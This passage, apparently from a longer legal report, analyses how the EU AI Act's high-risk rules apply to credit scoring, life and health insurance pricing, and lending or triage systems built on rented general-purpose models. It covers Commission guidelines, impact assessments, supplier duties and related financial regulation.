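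A bank must first decide whether its scoring software is an AI system. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes this as a continuing difficulty for financial firms. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude some long-established uses of linear and logistic regression but do not settle whether credit scoring is among them. Since logistic regression is still the default in regulated retail lending, some lenders will probably argue that the Act does not apply to them. Their argument is weak if a program learned the formula's weights from past loans, because recital 12 treats learning from data as a mark of AI. If a court accepted the argument, applicants would lose their right to an explanation under Article 86 but keep their rights under the GDPR and consumer credit law, which depend on automated processing.

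### Which credit systems are high-risk

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay what they owe under a contract. A credit score represents creditworthiness, for example as a number, a ranking or a label. A system is high-risk if its purpose is either to assess creditworthiness or to produce a credit score. Point 5(b) therefore covers the scoring system of a credit bureau that never lends, and a bank system that recommends "approve" or "refuse" without showing a score.

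The rule covers only assessments of individuals. It excludes loans to companies, even when the bank also checks the finances of an owner who backs the loan. The Commission counts sole traders as individuals but excludes systems that score an unincorporated business using only business data. That distinction is hard to defend for a self-employed plumber, who may lose her home if the business cannot pay its debts.

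The European Commission narrows the category using the word "essential" in the heading of point 5. It counts housing, electricity and telecommunications as essential services, along with bank accounts, payment services, ordinary loans, mortgages, higher credit card limits, and public schemes such as student loans. It excludes share purchases, premium credit cards and "special loans, such as leisure/travel loans". A provider that relies on this exclusion must show the authority that its system serves only non-essential services, because a system intended for both kinds is high-risk.

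Recital 58 of the Act expressly mentions access to financial resources, which is hard to read as excluding ordinary loans, though DLA Piper notes that some may find the inclusion of mortgages and general consumer lending too broad. The exclusion of travel loans is more questionable, because a bank judges an applicant for a €3,000 holiday loan on much the same facts as an applicant who needs €3,000 for a new boiler.

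The draft places many neighbouring systems outside point 5(b).

| System | High-risk in the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sets an interest rate using a score from another system | No | Pricing alone is not covered |
| Scores the applicant and sets the rate in one process | Yes | It also evaluates creditworthiness |
| Values a house or car offered as collateral | No | It assesses the asset |
| Calculates only how much capital a bank must hold | No | It plays no part in assessing the applicant |
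| Decides how much investors may borrow against their shares (margin credit) | No | The service is not essential |
| Looks for money laundering | No, unless it is also linked to assessing creditworthiness | It has another purpose |
| Detects forged payslips or identity documents | No | Fraud exception |
| Monitors existing loans for signs of default, for internal risk control only | No | The bank has already granted the credit |
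| Tells applicants how their answers may affect the chance of approval | No | It is not part of the bank's assessment |

Under the Commission's draft, a system that scores loan applicants is high-risk, but a separate system that turns the score into an interest rate is not. A bank might therefore explain the score and never explain the rate. If the score put an applicant in a group that pays 12% interest instead of 6%, she would pay about €1,100 more on €8,000 repaid over four years. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission treats linked systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. An authority could use that passage against a bank that had split its software to avoid the rules, though the draft's specific statement on pricing would help the bank.

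### Capital models and fraud checks

Banks must hold capital to absorb losses. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank can, with its supervisor's permission, calculate part of this requirement from its own estimates of how likely borrowers are to default. A system used only for this calculation is not high-risk, but one that also scores loan applicants is. If a bank uses separate systems for the two tasks, the European Commission would apply the high-risk rules only to the lending system, even if that system uses the capital system's rating as an input.

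That arrangement will be common, because banking law's "use test" requires banks to use their internal ratings in lending and risk management as well as in capital calculations. The arrangement could also hide the reason for a refusal. If the capital model's rating was the most important input, the lending system's technical documentation might describe it only as "internal rating, 1 to 20". The facts behind the rating would be in a system that the Act's documentation and logging duties do not cover.

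The exception applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose. A system that qualifies stays outside point 5(b) even if the lender uses its output to assess creditworthiness. If the software wrongly flags a genuine payslip as forged, the applicant could therefore be refused a loan without gaining a right to an explanation under Article 86. The exception does not cover money-laundering checks, because the Commission does not regard money laundering as financial fraud. Most of these checks fall outside point 5(b) anyway, since they do not predict whether anyone will repay.

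### Life and health insurance

Price matters more in point 5(c), which covers AI used for risk assessment and pricing. The European Commission defines risk assessment as evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer cover and on what terms, including exclusions, deductibles and limits. Pricing means the methods and criteria that determine the premium. Annex III joins the two with "and", but the Commission considers either one enough for the point to apply. Otherwise, an insurer could use AI to reject applicants and avoid the rules by setting premiums from an ordinary table.

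The Commission reads "life and health insurance" broadly, to include accident and sickness cover, private long-term care insurance, personal pension products and life insurance that pays off a borrower's loan after death. The term does not cover car insurance, home insurance or insurance-based investment products. A system that predicts the yearly medical costs of a whole risk group and uses them to calculate a premium is high-risk. A system that helps an insurer design a new product is not high-risk, as long as it does not assess or price individual cases.

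Claims handling is the largest omission from point 5(c). That provision does not cover a private insurer's software that recommends refusing to pay for a knee operation, although the Commission accepts that such decisions may affect a person's enjoyment of the insurance. In a public scheme, software that only flags applications for sickness benefit as possible fraud is high-risk under point 5(a), though the private patient may have just as much at stake. The difference comes from the wording of Annex III, which names only risk assessment and pricing for insurers, so the Commission could hardly remove it through guidelines.

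Insurers also have no exception for fraud detection. A pricing system with a built-in fraud detector is high-risk as a whole, but a genuinely separate fraud detector is not.

### Why profiling rules out the exemption

Article 6(3) lets providers exempt an Annex III system from high-risk status if it does a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human review, or prepares for an assessment. A system that profiles people remains high-risk even if it meets one of these conditions.

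The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone. The definition expressly mentions economic situation, health, reliability and behaviour. McCann FitzGerald expects many systems that assess creditworthiness to count as profiling (*Essential Services Spotlight*, 2026). Probably all would, since predicting whether a particular person will repay means evaluating her economic situation and reliability. Life insurers similarly evaluate an applicant's health.

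The exemption covers systems that do not materially influence a decision, and providers judge for themselves whether their system qualifies. Legislators excluded profiling from the exemption, so providers cannot make that judgement in the cases where a mistake about a person is most likely to matter. A vendor cannot claim the exemption for a credit score by arguing that the score is only "preparatory" and an officer makes the final decision. The European Commission also says that a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement.

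Office tools could still qualify for the exemption, such as software that sorts loan documents into folders, finds duplicates or returns incomplete forms. A tool that copies the monthly income from a payslip into a form could also qualify, but if it labels that income "unstable", it is evaluating the applicant. Even without the label, the exemption is doubtful if the tool feeds the income directly into a scoring system, because the Commission would exempt only components that are separable and whose outputs do not materially influence the case. Misreading €2,450 as €1,450, for example, would change the score.

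Employees can be profiled too. The Commission gives the example of a system that looks for inconsistent recruitment decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. By the same reasoning, a bank could use the exemption for software that compares completed loan decisions with earlier ones, but not if it also evaluated the loan officers' personal characteristics.

### Duties that existing financial rules satisfy

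Financial institutions already have to document their decisions, control their risks and answer to a supervisor. Some of these arrangements replace those the Act would otherwise require.

| Duty | What the Act accepts | What the institution still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management, as provider (Article 17) | Internal governance under financial law | Risk management, monitoring after sale and serious-incident reporting under the Act |
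| Technical documentation (Article 18) | Storage with other financial records | Include everything in Annex IV |
| Logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Storage with other financial records | Record the events Article 12 requires |
| Monitoring after sale, as provider (Article 72) | An existing monitoring system, if it gives equivalent protection | Add whatever the Act requires and the existing system lacks |
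| Monitoring in use, as deployer (Article 26) | Internal governance under financial law | Follow the instructions and appoint competent overseers |

The concessions mostly concern how a bank organises and stores its work. They do not reduce what a credit-scoring system must log or what its instructions for staff must include. Under Article 17, institutions that rely on their existing governance must also take harmonised standards into account, so the quality management standard published in October 2026 matters to banks too.

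A software vendor that sells scoring systems to banks normally gets none of this relief, because financial law does not regulate it as an institution. The vendor must set up the full quality-management system, even if the bank buying the software could have built it under the rules the bank already follows.

Article 74 makes the national financial supervisor the market surveillance authority when a regulated institution supplies or uses a high-risk system in direct connection with its financial services. A Member State may choose another authority if it ensures coordination. National authorities must also send the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, any findings that could be relevant to its work. The ECB does not enforce the Act. A vendor or credit bureau outside financial regulation may answer to a different authority from the bank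 that uses its scores, so investigating a single refusal could involve two market surveillance authorities and a data protection authority.

### What the financial authorities expect

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank supervisors, compared the Act with EU banking and payments law in November 2025. It found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new or revised guidelines, according to the financial regulation blog Regulation Tomorrow. For 2026 and 2027, it planned to promote a common approach among supervisors and cooperation between financial and market surveillance authorities. The findings are reassuring for banks that feared conflicting requirements, but they do not settle complaints about duplication, because compatible laws can still require a bank to do similar work twice.

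The insurance authority, EIOPA, published its opinion on AI governance and risk management in August 2025. The opinion covers systems that the Act neither bans nor classifies as high-risk, so it is most useful for the areas that point 5(c) leaves out, such as car insurance and claims handling. It is addressed to national supervisors and based on existing insurance law. EIOPA expects insurers to be able to explain outcomes meaningfully, in terms suited to the person asking. Where a model is hard to explain, it expects them to add other safeguards, such as closer human oversight. It also expects them to keep records of data and modelling methods so that results can be reproduced and traced.

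EIOPA therefore asks for more on reproducibility than the Act expressly requires even for high-risk systems. But its opinion is not binding law, and a customer cannot use it to demand an explanation. EIOPA planned to examine after two years how supervisors apply the opinion, which would be in August 2027.

In its revised guide to internal models, published in July 2025, the ECB expects capital models that use machine learning to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. Lenders could usefully apply the same test to credit scoring. The five-model combination that Pratama and Tseng tested might fail it, because the combination caught barely more defaults than a simpler random forest.

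The ECB wants explanations that let a bank's managers, model validators and supervisors judge whether a model is sound. Such an explanation might show that missed payments raise estimated risk across a portfolio of mortgages, but it would not tell an individual borrower why her rating fell. Still, a bank that has already produced these explanations for its capital model will find it easier to explain a lending system built on similar data.

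### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. For most Annex III uses, the duty applies only to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. Lenders and insurers must carry out the assessment for systems under points 5(b) and 5(c) even if they are entirely private.

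The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the organisation will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's instructions
- the human oversight
- what the organisation will do if a risk materialises, including how it will handle complaints

A bank might write that it will score about 40,000 loan applications a year and that recent immigrants are at particular risk because they have short credit histories. It could then plan to have an officer review every refusal based on missing history, and to compare refusal rates every three months. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or on one the provider has made. But the provider's assessment will rarely be enough alone, because the provider does not know where the bank will set its threshold.

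The bank must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update them when circumstances change. The Article does not give applicants a right to see the assessment, and it does not expressly forbid a bank from using a system after finding a serious risk.

On 16 November 2026, the Commission published a draft of the form that deployers will have to use for the fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office developed the form with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and it follows the list in Article 27. An explanatory notice covers who must make the assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties. The consultation runs until 15 January 2027, and some deployers will test the draft on one of their own systems. The final version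 will also be available as an online tool.

A separate and more detailed method, Mantelero's (2026) *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, came from the Commission's research department in May 2026. It is written for researchers who apply for EU money and is expressly not official guidance. Lenders do not have to follow it, but it offers a way to judge the size of a risk, which they will have to do. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, Mantelero rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people are exposed to it and how hard it is to undo. Mantelero does not convert the ratings into numbers or average them.

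Averaging the risks to different rights would be misleading. If a scoring system posed a low risk to nine rights and a very high risk to equal treatment, the average would be low even though the system might be refusing people because of where they were born. Mantelero's examples of AI that can affect consumer protection include credit scoring and setting premiums for life and health insurance.

Banks already assess risky data processing under the GDPR, and Article 27 of the AI Act lets them build on that work in the new fundamental rights assessment. Mantelero warns that in practice data protection assessments pay little attention to rights other than data protection. CECU (2025), a Spanish consumer federation, describes them as often minimal, with no publication or public participation. If banks copy their old answers into the new form, the new assessments could have the same weaknesses.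 CECU contrasts data protection assessments with several other methods, including one from the Council of Europe with an explicit option to stop a project.

### Following a refused loan from bureau to applicant

In the earlier refusal letter, the bank could tell Ms Peeters about her two missed card payments because the credit bureau had sent the bank her payment record. Suppose the bureau had instead sent only a score of 410 out of 1,000. The bank's scoring system, bought from a vendor, combines that score with her income, job and card balance and estimates an 8.4% risk of default. The bank's limit is 6%, so an officer refuses the loan.

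| Party | Role under the Act | What it knows | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | Provider and deployer of its own scoring system | The missed payments and their effect on its score | The score of 410 |
| Scoring vendor | Provider of the bank's system | How the system works and how it performed in tests | The system and its instructions for use |
| Bank | Deployer of the vendor's system | The application, the 8.4% estimate, the 6% limit and the officer's review | The refusal and its reasons |
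| Ms Peeters | Affected person | Her own finances | Corrections, if she learns what to correct |

The European Commission confirms in its draft that a credit bureau's system is high-risk even when another company uses the score to make the decision. It treats the bureau as the deployer, which makes the bank only a customer. Article 13 requires providers to give instructions to deployers, but here the bureau is both, so the article does not require it to give the bank the most important information: what a score of 410 means and which facts produced it.

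The bank can apply an explanation method to the vendor's system and find that the bureau score counted most. It can truthfully tell Ms Peeters this, but she will not learn that the problem was two missed payments. If the card company had reported somebody else's missed payments under her name, she would not know there was anything to correct.

Some information may also not reach the bank, since the vendor does not expressly have to give reasons for each applicant. How much more the bank can obtain will depend largely on its contract with the vendor.

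Information can also be lost inside the bank. Suppose software separate from the scoring system applies a rule against lending to people in their first three months at a new job. Someone who explains a refusal using only the scoring system's log could describe the score accurately but miss the actual reason. The officer's reasoning may also be missing if the software records only a click on "confirm".

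Ms Peeters can ask the bank for an explanation under consumer credit law and perhaps, after the SCHUFA ruling, the bureau under the GDPR. Even if both answer honestly, neither can easily tell her whether she would have received the loan without the missed payments, because each has only half of the calculation and the bureau does not know the bank's limit. The bureau would have to recalculate her score, which might rise from 410 to 560. The bank would then have to rerun her application with the new score, and might get an estimate of 5.1%.

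The bureau could solve much of this by sending the main reasons with each score, as credit scoring companies in the United States routinely do with short reason codes. The bank could also ask for the right to have scores recalculated after a complaint. The Act does not expressly require either. The bureau must make its own Article 27 assessment as a deployer, but it will struggle to describe the consequences of a low score when one customer refuses applicants below 450 and another charges them more.

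By March 2028, uncertainty about when Article 86 starts to apply will no longer affect her. According to slides that the Council of the EU published on the Omnibus proposal, the article could in any case have no practical effect until the classification rules applied.

### Complaints about duplication and gaps

Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported for the trade publication Risk.net that banks were pleased to get more time. Complaints about the Act's overlap with other rules predate the final amendment. *Comments on the European Commission’s proposal from 19 November 2025*, a statement in the German parliament's lobby register, has one section on how the Act relates to existing regulatory requirements and established reporting channels, and another on how Article 27 assessments fit with those under the GDPR.

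The complaint has limited force for governance and record storage, where the Act already defers to financial law, but it is more convincing for assessments. A bank that builds its own scoring system may have to validate the model under its internal rules, assess the data processing under the GDPR and assess the system's impact on fundamental rights under Article 27. Much of the system description will be the same each time. A good template could let the bank reuse that description while still requiring a separate assessment of discrimination, which data protection assessments tend to neglect. Financial law makes banks keep many records, but a record that a loan was refused does not replace a log that identifies the model version and the score.

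Consumer and digital rights groups see too little protection. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a European network of such groups, welcomes the rule that providers who use the Article 6(3) exemption must still register, but objects that the public database will contain less information about their systems. This should matter less in lending than elsewhere, because the exemption does not cover credit scoring. But having less information could make it harder to discover that a supposedly procedural tool, such as a payslip reader, was influencing loan refusals.

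The delay is a bigger concern for borrowers. ECNL, a non-profit that works on civil society law, warns in *AI Omnibus* that providers are likely to rush non-compliant systems to market before the new date. The exemption for older systems gives lenders a reason to do so. In the draft guidelines, the European Commission suggests that authorities consider what banking law regards as a material change when they decide whether a design change ends that exemption for scoring under the internal ratings-based approach.

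That would give banks a familiar test, but it could protect applicants poorly. Under banking law, whether a change is material depends partly on how much it reduces a bank's capital requirements. An update could barely affect those requirements while changing the result for people near the threshold, as Han's retrained credit model did. Under the Commission's approach, a bank might make such updates for years without having to bring the system under the Act.

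## Building on a closed model: who must supply what

Suppose the vendor of a bank's scoring system replaces its old formula with a large language model rented from another company through an API. The vendor is still responsible for the whole system, although it has never seen the model's weights or training data. The same applies to a hospital supplier that builds emergency triage software on a rented model.

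*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the companies in an AI supply chain into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The Act gives each company duties for its own part, but the company that sells the finished system can meet its duties only if the others give it enough information.

### Three ways to become the provider

The vendor is a provider because it developed the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party also becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

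- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

A hospital that puts its logo on a bought triage system can agree with the vendor that the vendor keeps the provider's duties. Article 25 does not provide for such an agreement when a company modifies a system or changes its purpose. A manufacturer is the provider of any AI safety component sold with its product under the manufacturer's name, so a company that sells ventilators under its own name is responsible for another firm's AI alarm inside them.

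When a new provider takes over, the original one stops being the provider of that particular system but must cooperate closely with the new one. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council specified that this includes, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, for instance for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one.

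Article 25(5) protects trade secrets and intellectual property, but it refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3. The reference to paragraph 3 looks like a numbering mistake, because that paragraph, on product manufacturers, does not require anyone to share information, while paragraph 4, on suppliers, does. Recital 88 extends the protection to suppliers anyway. A model maker can therefore probably withhold its weights and source code, but it may still have to help in other ways, such as letting the new provider run tests.

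### A bank that asks a chatbot to judge loans

Suppose a bank pays for a general chatbot, which its staff use to write letters and summarise meetings. In January 2028, the head of lending writes a page of standing instructions telling the chatbot to read each loan application and rate the risk of default from 1 to 10. Loan officers then refuse most applicants who score above 6.

If the chatbot was not high-risk before, the bank changed its intended purpose by writing one page of instructions, and so became the provider as well as the deployer, even though it wrote no code. It should therefore have written the technical documentation, arranged the logging and assessed the system's compliance before the first application.

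The chatbot's maker then has to cooperate, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. If the maker has ruled them out, the bank has all the provider's duties but no right to the maker's documentation under Article 25(2), and the bank is probably also breaching its contract. The bank could cite Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement with suppliers and contains no such exception. But a maker that has banned the use is unlikely to sign one, so the bank would have to stop using the chatbot for this purpose or find another supplier.

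If the bank instead builds its own lending tool on the model through a programming interface, it is the provider because it developed a new system. The duty to cooperate under Article 25(2) does not apply, because nobody has converted an existing system. The bank depends instead on its agreement with the supplier and on the duties Article 53 places on model makers.

### When a general chatbot is already high-risk

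The European Commission's draft classification guidelines could reverse the result for the chatbot. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. This applies especially where the system is capable of such uses and the provider could foresee them. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use.

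The maker of a broadly marketed chatbot would then be the provider of a high-risk system from the start. Using the chatbot for loans would not change its purpose, so the bank would be only a deployer unless it put its own name on the system or substantially modified it.

DLA Piper reads the draft as containing both approaches. It largely confirms that whoever directs a general tool to a high-risk use is responsible for compliance, but it also creates a presumption that broadly marketed tools have high-risk purposes. The bank would have to write the technical documentation itself under the first approach and would receive finished instructions for use under the second.

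The presumption has the advantage of putting the duties on the company that knows the model. But a maker that accepted them would have to prepare its chatbot for every use in Annex III, from grading exams to assessing asylum claims. Excluding all those uses in every document and advertisement would be much easier. The duties would then fall on any bank that ignored the exclusion, and the maker would no longer have to cooperate with that bank. The Commission's position might therefore leave such banks with less information than they would otherwise have.

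### What usage terms allow

The published terms of leading model makers restrict credit and medical uses without banning them. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* prohibits users of ChatGPT Agent from making automated decisions about credit, insurance or essential services "without human involvement", and from using the agent for regulated activities without following the applicable laws. A bank that ignored the AI Act would therefore breach the terms as well.

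OpenAI's general policies prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", according to *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* by the law firm Baker Donelson. The firm adds that Anthropic announced similar revisions in August 2025.

A bank whose officers review every score would comply with the rule on credit decisions, and a hospital whose nurses check every triage result could probably comply with the rule on medical advice. Both systems would still be high-risk under the Act. Because these terms allow high-risk uses under certain conditions, they are a weak basis for avoiding cooperation under Article 25(2) and would do little to rebut the presumption in the Commission's draft. A maker that wants either protection needs to say plainly that customers may not use its product to assess creditworthiness or triage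 patients at all.

### The written agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will receive. The help must be enough for the provider to comply fully with the Act, judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of things suppliers provide, confirming that the rule covers rented models.

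Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from the written agreement requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The maker of an open-weight model that anyone can download may therefore need a written agreement with a company it has never heard of. A licence that comes with the download might serve as the agreement, but this is not stated in Article 25.

Neither side can waive the duty, but they can decide how to fulfil it. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) sets out what a supplier might have to share for each of the Act's main requirements. For risk management, this includes the risks the supplier found and how it tested for them. For accuracy, it includes how performance varies and what might worsen it. After a serious incident, a supplier might have to report similar incidents in other customers' systems, which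 a triage company could hardly discover alone.

A provider that accesses a supplier's model through an interface can record what it sent and received, but it typically has no access to the logs on the supplier's servers. Article 19 requires the provider to keep only the logs under its control, so lacking the supplier's logs does not breach that duty. But if the supplier changed the model or its filters on the day of a disputed triage decision, the evidence may exist only in the supplier's records. Schnurr suggests that suppliers at least disclose whether they keep such logs, and share relevant ones when the provider suspects a risk.

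Many builders have no contract with the model maker because they rent the model from a cloud company, such as Amazon or Microsoft, which hosts models from several makers. An AI agent may also call a search engine or other web service, whose operator may not know that it is contributing to a loan decision. The lender cannot realistically sign an agreement with every such company.

Schnurr therefore proposes passing information along the chain of existing contracts, so that the lender asks the cloud company and the cloud company asks the model maker. Only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system would have duties under Article 25(4). Suppliers could also rule out high-risk use, unless their own conduct showed that they knew about and accepted it.

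The proposal is workable, but it would give model makers strong protection. A maker that sells only through cloud companies would owe the lender nothing directly under Article 25(4), and its duties to the cloud company would depend largely on their contract. Schnurr acknowledges that the article mostly does not cover these earlier links in the supply chain. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported the research project or gave input, though the paper states that the views are the author's own.

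Some information, such as details of security weaknesses, may be too sensitive to give to a customer. Schnurr suggests that a supplier could show it to an authority or a trusted third party instead. An independent auditor could then confirm, without revealing the tests, that the supplier had tested its model for bias. Article 25(4) does not expressly provide for this, so the contract would have to.

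The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 25 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). Its May 2026 draft on classification announced separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the AI Office was still developing them. The AI Office may also publish voluntary model contract terms, which would help small companies that have little power to negotiate with a large model maker.

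### What model makers owe builders

The European Commission's *Article 53* also requires makers of general-purpose models to give companies that intend to build on a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations well and to comply with the Act, whatever their contracts say. This duty took effect in August 2025, but makers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty with fines since August 2026.

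*Annex XII*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents. These include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it suits, the acceptable use policy, the licence, the architecture and number of parameters, and the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs. The maker must also explain how to integrate the model and give some information about its data, including the type, origin and curation methods.

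Makers of free and open-source models do not have to provide this documentation, unless the model is one of the most advanced, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk. A company that builds on a smaller open-weight model may therefore receive less documentation than one that rents a closed model, but it can examine the weights and keep a copy.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 turns these duties into a standard form. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) marks whether each item on the form is for builders, the AI Office or national authorities. Model makers give builders their items without being asked, but give national authorities theirs only on request, through the AI Office.

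Makers that sign the code also commit to answering builders' requests for further information needed to understand the model or comply with the Act, though they may withhold trade secrets. They must answer within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. They must also keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market, which could help someone investigating an old decision. But the code's transparency chapter does not require them to keep the old models running.

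The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Makers that have not signed the transparency chapter have the same duties under Article 53 but must show in another way that they meet them. A builder using their models therefore cannot count on the 14-day limit.

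### What the builder needs and what it gets

The table compares what the provider of a finished high-risk system must document with the minimum a model maker must supply under Annex XII and the code's form.

| The finished system needs | The model maker supplies | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Main design choices and the reasons for them (Annex IV) | Architecture and intended uses | How the maker trained the model, and why it made its main choices |
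| Origin, selection and labelling of training data (Annex IV) | Type and origin of the data, and methods of cleaning it | How the maker selected and labelled the data, which countries and languages they cover, and checks for bias |
| Signed reports of tests for accuracy, robustness and discrimination (Annex IV) | General information on capabilities and limitations | Test results |
| Versions and planned changes (Annex IV and Article 13) | Model name, version and up-to-date documentation | Advance notice of changes |
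| Performance for particular groups, when appropriate (Article 13) | Nothing specific | Error rates by group |
| Information for interpreting and explaining output, where applicable (Article 13) | Format of the output | Any account of how the model reaches an output |
| How to collect and interpret logs, where relevant (Article 13) | Nothing specific | Access to logs on the maker's servers |
| Expected lifetime and maintenance (Article 13) | Required hardware and software | How long the model will remain available |

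The maker often has the missing information already. In the code's form, the maker describes the training process, the reasons for key choices, the scope of the data and the measures against bias, but only authorities can obtain these descriptions. The form also gives builders only a range for the model's size, such as 100 to 500 billion parameters, although Annex XII calls for the number itself.

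A builder can produce some of the missing items itself, for example by running its triage system on past cases to measure how often the system underestimates the urgency of older patients' conditions. Testing won't reveal which hospitals' records the maker used for training or when the maker plans to retire the model, so the builder has to ask. Article 53 supports such a request if the builder can explain why it needs the answer to comply. A specific question, such as "Did the training data include emergency records in Dutch?", is more likely to succeed than a demand for everything about the data.

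### When fine-tuning makes the builder a model provider

Builders often fine-tune a rented model, training it further on their own examples. The Act does not say when this creates a new model with a new provider, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The European Commission has issued non-binding guidelines on this question. According to its *General FAQ*, a builder becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

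Makers of closed models often do not publish that figure. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the builder does not know it and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Few banks will come close to either threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. A bank that fine-tuned a model with 100 billion parameters on 50,000 old loan files of 2,000 tokens each would use about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, and even the lower threshold is more than 500 times as high. A builder that exceeded the threshold would have to document only its own changes, such as the new data and training methods, not the whole model.

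Even below the threshold, the bank is the provider of its lending system, and the loan files it used for fine-tuning must meet the Act's data quality rules. A hospital that fine-tuned a purchased triage system on a few thousand of its own cases could become that system's provider under Article 25, however little computing power it used. This is because the threshold is not part of the test for whether a high-risk system has been substantially modified.

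### Contract rights under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, gives banks and insurers further rights that hospital suppliers lack. It has applied since January 2025 and aims to keep financial firms running when their technology fails. Article 30 lists what their contracts with technology suppliers must contain. These rules very probably cover a hosted language model that a bank uses continuously.

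Every such contract must describe the service, state where the supplier processes data and ensure that the firm can recover its data. The supplier must also help after an incident and cooperate with the firm's supervisor. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the firm, an auditor the firm appoints and the supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit, including the right to copy relevant documents. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. This contract must also provide for an exit period, during which the supplier continues the service while the firm moves to another one.

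Assessing loans is probably a critical or important function under DORA for a consumer lender. If so, the lender's auditors could check how the model maker controls versions and protects logs, which would help trace a decision. However, DORA is about security and continuity, so the lender would struggle to use an audit to obtain training data or the reasons for a score.

The supplier must also report developments that could materially affect its ability to deliver the agreed service. A new model version that refuses more applicants might not count, because the service keeps running. To cover such changes, the bank can write a fixed model version and a notice period for changes into the agreed service levels. If the bank buys a finished scoring system, its contract is with the vendor, so it should require the vendor to secure matching rights from the model maker.

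### What authorities can find out

An authority investigating the bank's lending tool can obtain more information about the model than the bank can. Under Article 75 of the AI Act, a national authority that cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about a general-purpose model can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. The authority must keep the information confidential, so the bank might learn that its system does not comply without learning exactly what is wrong with the model.

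The procedure also comes late, because the bank must complete its technical documentation before it uses the system, and the authority can ask the AI Office for help only once an investigation has stalled.

If Google sold a credit-scoring tool built on its own Gemini model, the AI Office would supervise Google directly, because it made both the tool and the model. A bank that used the tool would still answer to its national authority. National authorities would also supervise a triage device made by Google, as they do other medical devices.

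Under *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the AI Office can order a company to provide access to a system the Office supervises, explain the system and preserve relevant data. It can also inspect premises, copy records, question staff and bring in outside experts. It can use many of these powers after a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. If a national authority asks it to look into a suspected breach, it has up to four months to say whether it will act.

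A hospital or bank that buys a system from the model's own maker therefore deals with one company, which has all the information and cannot blame a supplier for gaps in the file. But the buyer still sees only the instructions for use, and it depends on that company for the model, the system and the evidence that both work.

### Does the Act rule out closed models?

One could argue from Article 10 that the Act excludes closed models from high-risk uses. The article requires providers that use techniques involving the training of models to develop their systems on data that meet quality criteria, including being relevant and sufficiently representative. A triage company that does not know which countries or languages the training data cover can hardly show that the data meet these criteria. Schnurr reports that several observers believe providers in complex supply chains cannot fully comply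 on their own. Explanations are also difficult, since a lender must account for decisions made with the help of a model it cannot inspect.

The builder's best argument relies on Article 10(6), which applies the quality rules only to testing data if developing the system involves no model training. A company that rents a finished model and writes instructions for it can argue that it trains nothing. An opponent would reply that the model is part of the system and that someone trained it. Schnurr's list of information for Article 10 fits the opponent's reading better, because it includes the data a supplier used to train its model. If courts adopt the opponent's reading, builders will need more information than the code's form gives them and will have to obtain it by contract.

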